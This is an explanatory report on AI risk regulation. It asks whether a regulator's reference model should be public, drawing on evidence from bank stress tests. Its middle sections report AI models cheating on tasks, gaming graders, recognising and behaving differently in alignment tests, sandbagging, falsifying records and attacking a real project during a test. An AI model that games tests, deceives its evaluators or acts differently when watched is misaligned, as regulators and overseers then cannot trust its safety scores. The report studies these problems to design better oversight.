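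The same trick would work on a safeguard test. Suppose the regulator sends 100 harmful requests, and a system passes if no more than five get through. A developer's system has a true rate of 8%, which means $80 million of harm a year in the small model. It would pass a single test about 18% of the time. If the developer tests ten equally unsafe versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 86%. Choosing among versions isn't always gaming, since it can also find one that is truly safer. Testing the chosen version again would help distinguish the two cases, because an unsafe version that passed by luck would probably fail the second test.

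Results also depend on how the tester sets up the test, including the wording of the instructions, the tools available and the computing budget. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), describes a task that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the author added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced cheating from 57% to 53%.

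These experiments took a few days and covered one task, and the author calls them very tentative. They still show how much a developer might gain if it could choose the wording. It could report the 7% truthfully and describe its method in full, and readers wouldn't see the problem unless they knew about the other wording. Anterola and colleagues propose fixing the computing budget for the network attack, which would remove one such choice, but a regulator would have to remove many others.

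### Strong safeguards only while the regulator is testing

Window dressing means looking safer on the date of measurement and reverting afterwards. An AI developer could do this quickly because filters and account checks are separate from the AI model, so their settings can be changed without retraining it. The developer would also have a commercial reason to relax them, since strict filters block some legitimate customers as well as attackers.

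Suppose the developer in the small model tightens its filters for one week of testing, so that 5% of misuse attempts get through, and lets 10% through for the other 51 weeks. The regulator measures an expected harm of $50 million a year and passes the system, but the actual figure is about $99 million. Keeping the equations and the test requests secret would not prevent this, because the developer only needs to know when the testing takes place.

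There is little public evidence on whether AI developers have done this to a government tester. The nearest parallel is again Chatbot Arena, where Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the public leaderboard was the one customers could use. The versions could differ innocently, since developers update their systems all the time. A regulator would have the same problem even with an honest company, because last month's result may describe a system that no longer exists.

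### Staying just under the pass mark

A firm can also respond to a published pass mark by raising its risk to the limit. Imagine a developer whose safeguards let through 3% of attempts, for an expected harm of $30 million. If it doesn't know the limit, it may stay at 3% in case of a bad result, much as banks held extra capital they called "uncertainty buffers". Once it learns that the limit is $50 million, it can loosen its filters until 5% get through. Its report is still accurate, and its score is worse than before, but the real risk has risen by two-thirds because the regulator published the limit. If five such developers did this, their total expected harm would rise from $150 million to $250 million, and all five would still pass.

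Whether that is bad depends on how the regulator chose the limit. If $50 million is the level at which the benefits of a more permissive system outweigh the harm, the extra margin was wasteful. If it was a compromise or a rough guess, the margin was useful protection against error.

A limit for each product also gives developers a reason to split one product into two. Suppose the company offers the original system, with $100 million of expected harm, under two names, and each attracts half of the attempts. Each product then has an expected harm of $50 million. A regulator that assesses them separately would pass both, even though the total expected harm is still $100 million.

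Test scores also have cut-offs. An AI model that reliably completed 31 steps of the 32-step network attack would not trigger Anterola and colleagues' rule on stronger protections, although a skilled attacker might do the last step by hand. A developer that knew this could concentrate on preventing complete runs rather than reducing how much the model helps attackers.

### Giving up independent risk analysis

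Comparing a regulator's risk estimate with a developer's is useful only if the two are independent. Once the reference model is public, the easiest way for a developer to prepare its own estimate is to copy the regulator's method. The two estimates will then agree almost perfectly, and the regulator will learn very little from comparing them.

The small model also gives a developer a reason not to look for problems. Suppose the company with a measured harm of $10 million has its analysts study the attack types that the tests leave out, and they work out that the true figure is $64 million. The company would be reporting itself as over the limit if it submitted their estimate. Had it never asked for the study, it could honestly say that it knew of no reason to doubt the official result.

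When every company relies on the same model, they all share its blind spots. This is called model monoculture. SWE-bench Verified is a small-scale example. The industry treated it as a standard measure while some of its tests were rejecting correct answers. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. These were the hard problems, so that figure doesn't apply to all 500, but at least 16% of the whole set was faulty. Three experts had checked every problem before the set was released, and OpenAI published its findings a year and a half after the release.

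The flaws became known because a company that had helped create the standard still had staff investigating it. Developers could keep doing such work under a public reference model, but they would have little reason to report errors that favour them.

### When nobody intends to game the test

Some of these distortions can occur without anyone at the company deciding to cause them. The problems in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions were on the public internet, and developers train on large amounts of public text. In its account of the benchmark, OpenAI doesn't accuse any developer of cheating. A published reference model and its test tasks could enter training data in the same way.

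Training can also make an AI model sensitive to what its graders reward. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another program, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn the intended task, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Its behaviour can look identical in both cases as long as the grader rewards the right things.

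*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents about its grader. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, and the other's said that it rewards honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9% of the time. With a version from earlier in the training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so further training had made the model much more responsive to what it believed about its grader. Neither version had gone through safety training, and the released o3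 may behave differently.

Højmark and colleagues changed AI models' behaviour by training them on documents about what a grader rewards. A published reference model would be that kind of document. If it ended up in training data, along with years of commentary on it, future AI models might learn to satisfy the test even if no one intended them to. The effect would probably be much weaker than in the experiment, which used a high concentration of such documents. No one appears to have measured it at a realistic concentration.

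AI models also increasingly recognise tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined the part of o3's training that was meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They used tests of alignment, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The model's written reasoning identified these as alignment tests in 2% of cases at the start and 20.6% by the end, although this part of the training included no such tests. On tests of ability, the figure stayed at zero. A reference model's measurements of safeguards and behaviour may therefore be more exposed to this problem than its measurements of capability. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the firm Neo Research had found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also tell when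 they were being tested. Researchers have also seen models underperform on purpose or try to avoid oversight, which could distort a risk estimate without the developer's knowledge.

The UK AI Security Institute encountered test recognition while investigating one of its own evaluations. According to its summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 but caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation and tested several models in it. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models, but its reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in an alignment test, which the investigators think could explain part of the improvement. They excluded OpenAI's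 GPT-6 Astra from some results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model writes in its reasoning that nothing is real. If a regulator discounted such cases, a developer whose system often made this mistake would get too low a risk estimate.

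Recognizing a test can make a system look less safe. In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. The largest gaps were in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

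In a further experiment, telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was false. The line that peralice added to the cheating task also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, so their results may have different explanations.

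These findings suggest that announcing a test affects scores less than explaining its purpose. If a regulator publishes the purpose of each test and models learn it, scores could change even though the safeguards have not. Some of that change might make the scores more accurate, since Hsu and Arnesen's tests made the models look worse than they were in real use. Scores from a secret test can also be wrong if models misunderstand the task.

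### Telling gaming from real improvement

If a developer has really improved its safeguards, they should also perform better on requests it has never seen and on attacks that the published tests leave out. In the worked example, suppose a tester tries 100 requests using covered attacks and 100 using uncovered ones. For the developer that improved only on covered attacks, about one covered request and ten uncovered requests would get through. For the developer that halved all its failures, about five of each would. A gap is more suspicious if it appears only after publication, because a gap that existed before might just mean that the uncovered attacks are harder to block.

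Fresh tests have sometimes given reassuring results. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had competed on for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the systems that had done best before mostly did best again. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of school maths problems that matched a public benchmark in style and difficulty. The ranking again stayed largely the same, though some language models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of this.

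This is good evidence against the view that every published test soon becomes worthless. It is less reassuring for a regulator with a pass mark, because passing depends on the score itself, not its rank. Suppose every developer's true failure rate were twice what the published test showed. The test would still rank developers correctly, but a system with a measured harm of $30 million would really be at $60 million, over the limit. The researchers in these studies also did not need a particular score to be allowed to release a product.

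Testers can also look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared AI models' solutions to its coding problems with the official ones and did not find the many near-copies that would be expected if the models had memorised the official fixes. The paper rightly says that this doesn't prove the absence of contamination. It also notes that Anthropic screens SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation and leaves the suspect ones out of its headline scores. *Cross-Context Verification* assumes that a model which has memorised a solution will repeat it in separate sessions, while one that works the problem out will produce varied solutions.

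These methods work better for code than for safeguards. A software fault can be fixed in many ways, so an exact copy of a fix stands out. But a refusal usually looks the same whether the system has learned to recognise one particular request or the danger behind it. To tell the difference, a tester would have to change the request and see whether the system still refuses.

Evidence from real use shows that tuning to a test can be just what a regulator should want. OpenAI paused its internal use of a new model, built for long tasks, after a series of incidents, then turned the failures into tests. It reports that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is a company describing its own product, but the result makes sense. The tests reproduced things that had actually gone wrong, so the easiest way to pass them was to fix the faults. In the small model, this is the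 case where the tests cover the attacks people are really making.

Evidence from real use matters most when a model can recognise tests, because then even a fresh test may give a false result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a case they could not resolve. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, it did so in 95.2% of runs late in its abilities training and in only 0.7% by release. Over the same period, the share of runs in which it wrote about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons. The same low score could also mean that it learned to leave its thoughts about the grader out of its written reasoning, in which case its good behaviour could still depend on them.

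Records of how the system behaves with real customers would help settle such cases, but outsiders can rarely get them. As OpenAI points out on its alignment blog, user conversations are private, so laboratories usually can't share them with independent researchers. The developer being checked therefore often has the best evidence of whether its score reflects the actual risk.

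## What banks did when stress-test models and scenarios were known

The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, was the first US regulator to tie capital requirements to a stress test, and it published the whole test, including the equations. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, then keep them or sell them with a guarantee against default. Both companies reported more than enough capital to pass the test in all 24 quarters it was in force. In June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. Three months later the government judged both insolvent and took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

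### How OFHEO's test worked and why it failed

Congress ordered the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 1992, and their regulator, OFHEO, took until 2001 to finish the rule. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) rebuilt the test's most important part, the model for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. These loans made up about three quarters of the two companies' business.

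OFHEO used past loans to estimate how the chance of default depended on the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the house, the probability that the borrower owed more than the house was worth, and a few other factors. It then adjusted the equations to reflect the worst regional losses it could find, on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. Every quarter it applied the equations to the companies' current loans over ten hypothetical years, once with sharply rising interest rates and once with sharply falling ones. In both cases, house prices followed the path they had taken in one southern region from 1984 to 1993. Each company needed enough capital to survive all ten years, plus 30% for bad management and other operating risks.

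The law required that anyone with the right data be able to apply the test. OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box" and that the companies should be able to use it to anticipate their requirements.

OFHEO estimated the equations on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them. At the end of 2007, the actual two-year default rate on the companies' 30-year loans was about 2%, but the equations predicted about 0.5%. Frame and colleagues had used the actual path of house prices and interest rates in the equations, so a better scenario would not have closed this gap. The relationships the equations described had changed. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a house's value was about four times as likely to default as a loan for less than 60%, but by the end of 2008 it was 16 times as likely.

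The researchers then calculated what the test would have shown if OFHEO had re-estimated its equations every quarter, and what it would have shown with extra variables such as credit scores and local unemployment. They compared the estimated losses with the legal minimum capital for loan guarantees, 0.45% of the loans.

| Version of the model | When estimated losses passed 0.45% | Estimated losses when the government took over |
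|---|---|---|
| As OFHEO ran it | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

OFHEO's own version therefore gave its warning in the quarter when the companies collapsed.

The house-price scenario was also mild. Its prices fell 11% from peak to trough, whereas actual US prices fell almost 18%. The scenario also had prices rising slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are most likely to default. With the actual price path and the best version of the equations, the test would have given a warning in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. Frame and colleagues criticise the early rise more than the size of the fall, because a regulator that prepared for every conceivable disaster would demand far too much capital.

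Both companies would have passed even this improved test until 2006, because it counted only the loans they already held. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to model future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative.

### A stale model rather than proven gaming

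The OFHEO study shows that a published model became outdated, but not that the companies gamed it. In their 2013 draft, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen wrote that publication let the companies "successfully manage to the stress test" by taking on risks the model missed, such as borrowers with weak credit histories. The 2015 version says only that publication would have allowed this. Neither version compares the companies' lending before and after OFHEO published its equations.

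Some of the study's results count against the idea. If the companies had taken on many more borrowers with weak credit, adding credit scores and loan documentation to the equations should have improved the forecasts greatly. Adding them made no significant difference, while local unemployment and more detailed house prices helped most. The 10th-percentile credit score for new loans fell only from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007.

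The companies also had little to gain from lowering their stress-test requirement, because a separate legal minimum required more capital. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% of its assets from 2003 to 2007, while its legal minimum was between 3% and 4.5%. The stress-test requirement might have been low because the companies had already learned to manage it, but the study can't show whether they had.

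Publication may still have contributed to the failure by making the model harder to update. OFHEO had to publish a proposal and take comments before changing a coefficient, and Frame and colleagues think this discouraged it from improving the model. They also blame politics. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and after OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a provision in OFHEO's 2005 budget made the money conditional on replacing its director. A secret model would in principle have been easier to update, but an agency this weak might not have dared to update it, so this one case can't separate the effect of publication from that of political pressure.

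OFHEO's experience also shows the limits of outside scrutiny. Anyone could read the equations, and prominent economists did study the standard. In 2002 Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded, in a series of papers named after Fannie Mae, that a company meeting it ran an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. OFHEO never re-estimated the model, whatever criticism it received, though publication did let researchers work out years later exactly what had gone wrong. An AI regulator that needed a round of public comment for every new coefficient would have the same difficulty keeping its model up to date, but much sooner, because the tests behind its estimates can become outdated within months.

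### What the Federal Reserve disclosed before 2025

The Federal Reserve chose partial disclosure. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the US authorities tested the 19 largest banks and published the results. The tests became annual, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made them compulsory for a larger group. The Federal Reserve published its hypothetical recessions each year, and in 2013 it issued a policy explaining how it designed them, but it described its models only in outline. In 2019 it added the key variables in each model and projected loss rates for hypothetical loan portfolios, so a bank could see roughly how severely the test treated a type of loan without knowing the equation.

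Besides gaming by individual banks, the Federal Reserve feared that publishing its models in full could let a single shock hurt all the largest banks at once. In a 2017 notice quoted in *United They Fall* (Gandhi and Purnanandam, 2021), it warned that if these banks all changed their businesses to suit the models, their holdings could become more alike.

Banks could predict much of their stress-test results without seeing the Federal Reserve's equations. According to the literature review in Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both. The review also reports that Gallardo and colleagues (2016) found that steadier results had made it easier for banks to estimate the Federal Reserve's projections. The more sophisticated banks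 then managed their spare capital more aggressively.

Secrecy therefore didn't stop a bank from guessing its next result, but a bank could do so without knowing how to change that result. If its loans were much the same as last year's and the model hadn't changed, its result would be much the same too, whether or not it understood the model. Covas (2017) found that banks' own projections kept differing from the Federal Reserve's in ways that were only partly predictable, which suggests that the banks still lacked some of the information in the equations.

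Secrecy also made it harder to check the supervisor. Bird and colleagues (2015) found signs that the Federal Reserve's published results were too lenient on large banks and too harsh on poorly capitalised ones. They had to infer this because they could not rerun the models. If they are right, the Federal Reserve was influencing the results in a way that publishing the models should make harder.

### American banks became more alike

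Cornett and colleagues (2020) compared American banks that take the stress test with those that don't. According to Sahin (2020), they found that tested banks lowered their dividends significantly more than untested ones. *Gaming the Test?* (Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj, 2025) cites the study as evidence that American banks managed their capital ratios ahead of the tests.

A lower dividend by itself is weak evidence of gaming, because the retained money can absorb losses and makes the bank safer for as long as the bank keeps it. The lower dividend is window dressing only if the bank pays the money out after the test.

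Banks also changed their lending. Bräuning and Fillat (2019), in *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks*, measured how similar banks' portfolios were, using confidential records of individual business and commercial-property loans that large banks report to the Federal Reserve every quarter. Between 2011 and the end of 2016, similarity among the tested banks rose by more than 5% on average, while untested banks mostly left their portfolios unchanged. Banks that had done badly in the test made their portfolios more like those of banks that had done well.

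Each bank spread its loans across more industries and regions, which made it safer on its own. But the banks all did this in similar ways, so the system as a whole became more concentrated. The later version, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2025), attributes the change to banks cutting back on the kinds of loan that lose most in the test. Banks could do this without knowing the model's equations because the Federal Reserve published each bank's results, so a weak performer could see which banks had done well and lend more like them.

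These findings fit the worry about model monoculture, but they don't show that the banks became more dangerous overall. Capital rose substantially over the same period, and a system of similar banks with large buffers may be safer than one of different banks with small buffers. The tested banks were also the largest, and other post-crisis rules applied mainly to large banks.

Gandhi and Purnanandam looked for the same effect in share prices. After removing the effect of wider stock market movements, they found that the average correlation between two banks' returns was at most 0.10 from 1987 to 2008 and between 0.10 and 0.15 from 2009 to 2013. It had reached about 0.40 by the end of 2019. Insurers and other financial companies showed no such rise.

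Only about a third of the overall increase since 2013 can be tied to the tests. Tested banks' correlation rose by 0.08 to 0.10 more than that of untested banks. The rest of the increase may have other causes, such as interest-rate policy or changes in how investors trade bank shares. However, banks that failed a test moved closer to the other tested banks afterwards, which is hard to explain by anything that affected all banks equally.

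Their last experiment comes closest to measuring gaming. They built a measure of risk that was statistically unrelated to the factors in the Federal Reserve's scenarios, and found that tested banks' exposure to that risk had grown compared with untested banks'. This would happen if banks were moving risk to places the test didn't cover. But the measure relies on share prices, which reflect what investors believe as well as what banks hold, so the result doesn't show which loans or trades carried the extra risk, or that anyone chose them to beat the test.

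### European banks prepared for a known date

The strongest evidence of window dressing comes from Germany. On 23 October 2013 the European Central Bank (ECB) announced a review of the assets of 130 large euro-area banks before a stress test the following year. The review would cover what the banks held on 31 December 2013, so they had about ten weeks to change their holdings. They probably had not prepared in advance, because the timing and criteria surprised investors and bank shares fell.

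*Stressed Banks?* (Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues, 2020) uses monthly records of every security that each German bank held and quarterly records of its loans. It compares how reviewed banks and banks too small for the review treated the same security or the same borrower.

| Change at reviewed banks, compared with others | Size |
|---|---|
| Holdings of top-rated securities | Up 3.5% to 4.0% |
| Holdings of the riskiest securities | Down 26% |
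| Lending to safer companies | Up 2.6% to 4.2% |
| Lending to the riskiest companies | Down 3% |

After the review ended in July 2014, the banks bought back the riskier securities in full but did not fully restore the riskier lending. The difference makes sense because a bank can sell a bond in minutes and buy it back later, whereas a company that has lost its loan may find another lender or go without. Abbassi and colleagues found that the affected companies produced, invested and employed less.

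Banks often tidy their accounts at year-end, so the researchers repeated the comparison for the ends of 2012 and 2014, when there was no such review. They found no significant effect in those years, but a similar pattern appeared at the end of 2015, before the next stress test. This makes an ordinary year-end effect very unlikely.

They also found that investment funds, which face no comparable tests, bought the securities that the banks sold. This was especially true of funds that already held securities issued by those banks. The official measure improved, but some of the risk had only moved to companies connected to the banks.

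Barbieri and colleagues found a milder version in the European tests of 2021 and 2023. They compared the tested banks, 79 in the first exercise and 95 in the second, with smaller, untested banks that had similar business and risk. In the quarter before a test, the tested banks' capital ratios rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points relative to the others. The rise was up to 2 percentage points among the 25% of banks that later scored worst, while the best 25% showed no significant change. The banks did this mainly by reducing their risk-weighted assets rather than by raising capital. The effect faded once the test was under way.

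Weak banks could expect to do poorly again, since 40–50% of the banks in the bottom quarter of one test were also in the bottom quarter of the next. The incentive to improve their results was therefore strongest for the banks that supervisors most needed to assess accurately. While the tested banks were improving their capital ratios, their liquidity coverage ratio fell by 30%. This ratio compares easily sold assets with the cash a bank would need in a short crisis.

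This comparison is less well controlled than the German one. Even after matching, the typical tested bank was about 18 times as large as its untested match, and large banks may manage their balance sheets differently for reasons unrelated to the tests. The researchers checked that the pattern went beyond normal year-end adjustments.

European banks' portfolios became about 1% less alike before the tests and about 2% less alike during and after them, the opposite of the American result. One possible reason is that European banks run their own models in these tests and so have no single model to converge on, whereas the Federal Reserve applies one model to every bank. Neither study tests this explanation, and the studies also cover different years and measure similarity differently. A reference model that a regulator applied to every AI developer would be closer to the American arrangement.

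### Banks that could change the model itself

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's bank stress tests, gives every bank the same scenario and general method. Each bank then projects its losses with its own models, and supervisors challenge the results. This resembles checking AI developers' own estimates against a reference model.

Niepmann and Stebunovs asked whether banks adjusted their models between the 2014 and 2016 tests to keep projected losses down. They couldn't see the models, so they estimated them from the detailed projections that the EBA publishes. For each bank, they fitted an equation of this form:

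log(l ÷ (1 − l)) = a + b × F

Here l is the share of loans the bank expects to lose, and F summarises a country's economic growth, unemployment and inflation in the scenario. The numbers a and b describe the bank's model, with b measuring how strongly its losses respond to the economy. The researchers estimated a and b separately for 2014 and 2016, and for household and corporate loans. They could then run one year's model on the other year's scenario and see how much of the change in losses came from the model.

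The banks that would have lost most from the change of scenario changed their models most in their own favour. If all the banks had kept their 2014 models, their losses in the 2016 test would have been higher by an average of 1.7% of their core capital. For the ten banks that gained most, the figure was 15%. These figures come from the 2018 draft of the paper, which the *Journal of Banking and Finance* published in 2024.

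Investors' reactions support the idea that the lower losses did not reflect lower risk. When the EBA published the results, share prices and the cost of insuring debt against default both rose more for banks with larger model-driven reductions in losses. If investors had thought these banks were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. The pattern makes more sense if they expected lower capital requirements and therefore higher dividends.

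These findings call for caution because they rest on 50 observations and on estimated models. If the estimate of a bank's 2014 model overstates its losses under the 2016 scenario, the scenario change will look worse than it was and the later model change will look more favourable. Errors alone could therefore produce some of the pattern. Some changes were also real improvements. Banks whose models had most underestimated losses in 2014 tended to make them stricter, and the models' overall accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, a column by Niepmann and Stebunovs for general readers, described some banks as "manipulating the results". The evidence supports a suspicion of manipulation but doesn't prove it, because it can't show why a bank changed its model.

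Other research makes the suspicion more plausible. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a study of German banks by Behn and colleagues (2016), which found that banks allowed to set capital requirements with their own risk models underestimated defaults. Loans made under that system had lower official risk but higher actual losses. An ECB article (2019) also acknowledged that stress tests built on banks' own models may be open to gaming, since banks want to look resilient.

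For AI, this is an argument for the regulator having a reference model, whether or not it publishes it. A developer that writes its own risk model can lower its risk estimate without changing its safeguards or training its system on the tests.

### Scrutiny can reduce risk

Supervisors in Europe compare banks' stress-test projections with their own benchmarks, question the banks and can make them revise their figures. According to Barbieri and colleagues' summary, Kok and colleagues (2023) found in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* that this scrutiny reduces the risks that banks take, and that the effect is separate from that of capital requirements. It appears to be strongest in banks that already manage their risks well.

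This matters for the choice between openness and secrecy because supervisors can scrutinize a bank without hiding their model. They can ask why the bank has changed its loss estimates whether or not it has read their equations. However, the study is not a controlled experiment. Supervisors question some banks more than others, and a bank that attracts attention may have had other reasons to reduce its risks.

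Niepmann and Stebunovs found tentative evidence of the same effect. Between 2014 and 2016, the accuracy of loss models improved more at banks with little spare capital than at stronger banks, perhaps because supervisors had examined the weaker banks' models more closely. If so, closer scrutiny improved the models at some of the banks with the most reason to distort them.

### Known dates and scenarios, and known equations

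Banks in these studies knew different things about their tests.

| Test | Scenario | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO, 2002 to 2008 | Public and fixed in the rule | Public in full |
| Federal Reserve, before October 2025 | Public, new each year | Outlines only, with sample loss rates from 2019 |
| European tests | Public, new for each test | Each bank's own, checked against secret benchmarks |

The entry on benchmarks comes from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, which noted that the European Banking Authority (EBA) does not publish the figures it uses to estimate loan losses in a scenario.

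The best evidence of window dressing therefore comes from banks that did not know the supervisor's equations. In the 2021 and 2023 tests, the EBA published its method in November and used banks' balance sheets from 31 December, but did not release the final scenario until the end of January. Knowing the balance-sheet date and roughly what the test would penalise was enough for banks to adjust their balance sheets before they saw the scenario.

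American banks grew more similar because they knew the scenarios and one another's results. Most of that change happened before 2019, when the Federal Reserve had still said little about its models. European loss models, by contrast, changed because the banks could rewrite the equations. A bank that can only read an equation must change its business, or at least its accounts, to get a better score.

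OFHEO is therefore the only one of these cases in which firms knew a regulator's complete equations, and it cannot be used to test whether they exploited them. The Federal Reserve's full models became public only in October 2025, and there appears to be no comparable study of the period since. Such a study could identify loans whose risk the published equations understate and check whether tested banks have made more of them since October 2025 than untested banks have.

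## The Federal Reserve's decision to publish its full models

On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve released the full documentation of its stress-test models. This decision is the closest real case to the choice an AI regulator would face. The Federal Reserve's governors disagreed publicly about whether disclosure would make the test easier to game.

### What the Board released

The Federal Reserve published the equations, variables and coefficients (the numbers that determine how strongly each variable affects the result) of all 21 component models. It also published each model's assumptions and limitations, the reasons for its design and a discussion of alternatives. The reasons and alternatives help critics, who can't tell from an equation alone why the Federal Reserve chose it.

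Some of the models project losses on loans, others project trading losses or income, and the rest combine these figures into a capital ratio for each of nine future quarters. For most types of loan, the projected loss in a quarter is:

chance of default × share of the debt lost after a default × amount owed at default

Suppose borrowers owe a bank $1 billion, 4% of them will default and the bank will lose 40% of what the defaulters owe. The projected loss is $16 million. A bank that knows the official model's coefficients can do this calculation before it makes a loan. If the model puts the chance of default at 2% and the bank believes it is 4%, the bank knows the test will miss half of the loss the bank expects. AI risk models that multiply an attack's chance of success by its damage have much the same structure.

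The Board did not publish the results of its internal checks on the models, though it asked whether it should. It also proposed to give each bank extra details of that bank's own results that competitors would not see.

The documentation included changes the Board wanted to make to the models. In the 2024 and 2025 tests, these changes and a redesigned market scenario would have raised the banks' projected capital ratio under stress by an average of 0.29 percentage points. That would have cut the capital they had to hold by about 2.2%. Because the Board proposed disclosure and a slightly easier test together, researchers will find it harder to separate the effects of the two. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by publishing its current model before changing it.

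### The yearly process

The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as reported by Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. They largely follow the 2025 proposals, according to Bao Yilong, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Board had proposed this calendar:

| Deadline | What the Board publishes |
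|---|---|
| 15 October, the year before the test | Proposed scenarios, with at least 30 days for comments |
| 15 February | Final scenarios |
| 15 May | Full model documentation, including any changes |
| 30 June | Results |

The duty to take comments before changing a model covers only "material" changes. The proposal counted a change as material if it could move one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or all the banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1 points in either direction.

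The Board has to consult only on new models and conceptual changes. It can still re-estimate an existing equation on newer data without consultation, and it does this for many of its models every year. This avoids one of the obstacles that may have kept OFHEO's model of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac out of date. An AI regulator would need a similar exemption.

The threshold has a weakness because the Board proposed to assess each change separately. Five changes that each raised a bank's projected ratio by 0.15 points would add up to 0.75 points without requiring consultation. The Board asked for views on whether to add the effects together. It would still have to publish the small changes by 15 May, so outsiders could see them before the results came out.

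The process also makes urgent changes to the models harder. During the Covid-19 pandemic, hotel occupancy fell below anything in the commercial property model's data, and the Board adjusted the model during the test to avoid absurd results. Under the new process, the Board would have to take comments before making such an adjustment if it were material.

### Choosing dates that banks can't prepare for

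The Board used to test balance sheets from 31 December and publish the final scenarios by mid-February, when banks could no longer change the holdings being tested. To take comments on the scenarios, the Board has to publish a draft in October. If it still tested balance sheets from 31 December, a bank would have more than two months to sell assets that did badly under the draft scenarios, and could buy them back in January. The Board therefore proposed to test balance sheets from 30 September.

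The drawback is that the balance sheets will be nine months old, rather than six, when the results come out at the end of June. The Board acknowledged that a bank's holdings and the economy can both change substantially in a single quarter.

The earlier date stops banks from tailoring their holdings to a scenario they have just read, but they can still prepare for 30 September. They will know the date and the models, and the Board is publishing detailed guides to how it designs scenarios. The Board acknowledged that the guides would let banks anticipate the path of the main variables. European banks improved their capital ratios before stress tests without having seen the final scenarios, so the earlier date probably gives only partial protection.

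Trading needs a different protection because a bank can change its positions within hours. For banks with large trading businesses, the test includes a "global market shock", a sudden change in prices, interest rates and other market conditions. The Board applies the shock to each bank's positions on one day. It chooses a different day each year and has usually told the banks the date about two weeks after it has passed.

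The test applies the shock to a bank's positions on a single day, which under the old rules had to fall between 1 October and 1 March. The Board proposed to widen this window from five months to a full year, ending on 30 September before the test. If the Board picked the day at random, a bank that reduced its risks for two weeks would have about a one in 11 chance of covering that day under the old rules and about a one in 26 chance under the new ones. The new window also closes before the Board publishes the shock, so a bank can't use the published details to change the positions being tested.

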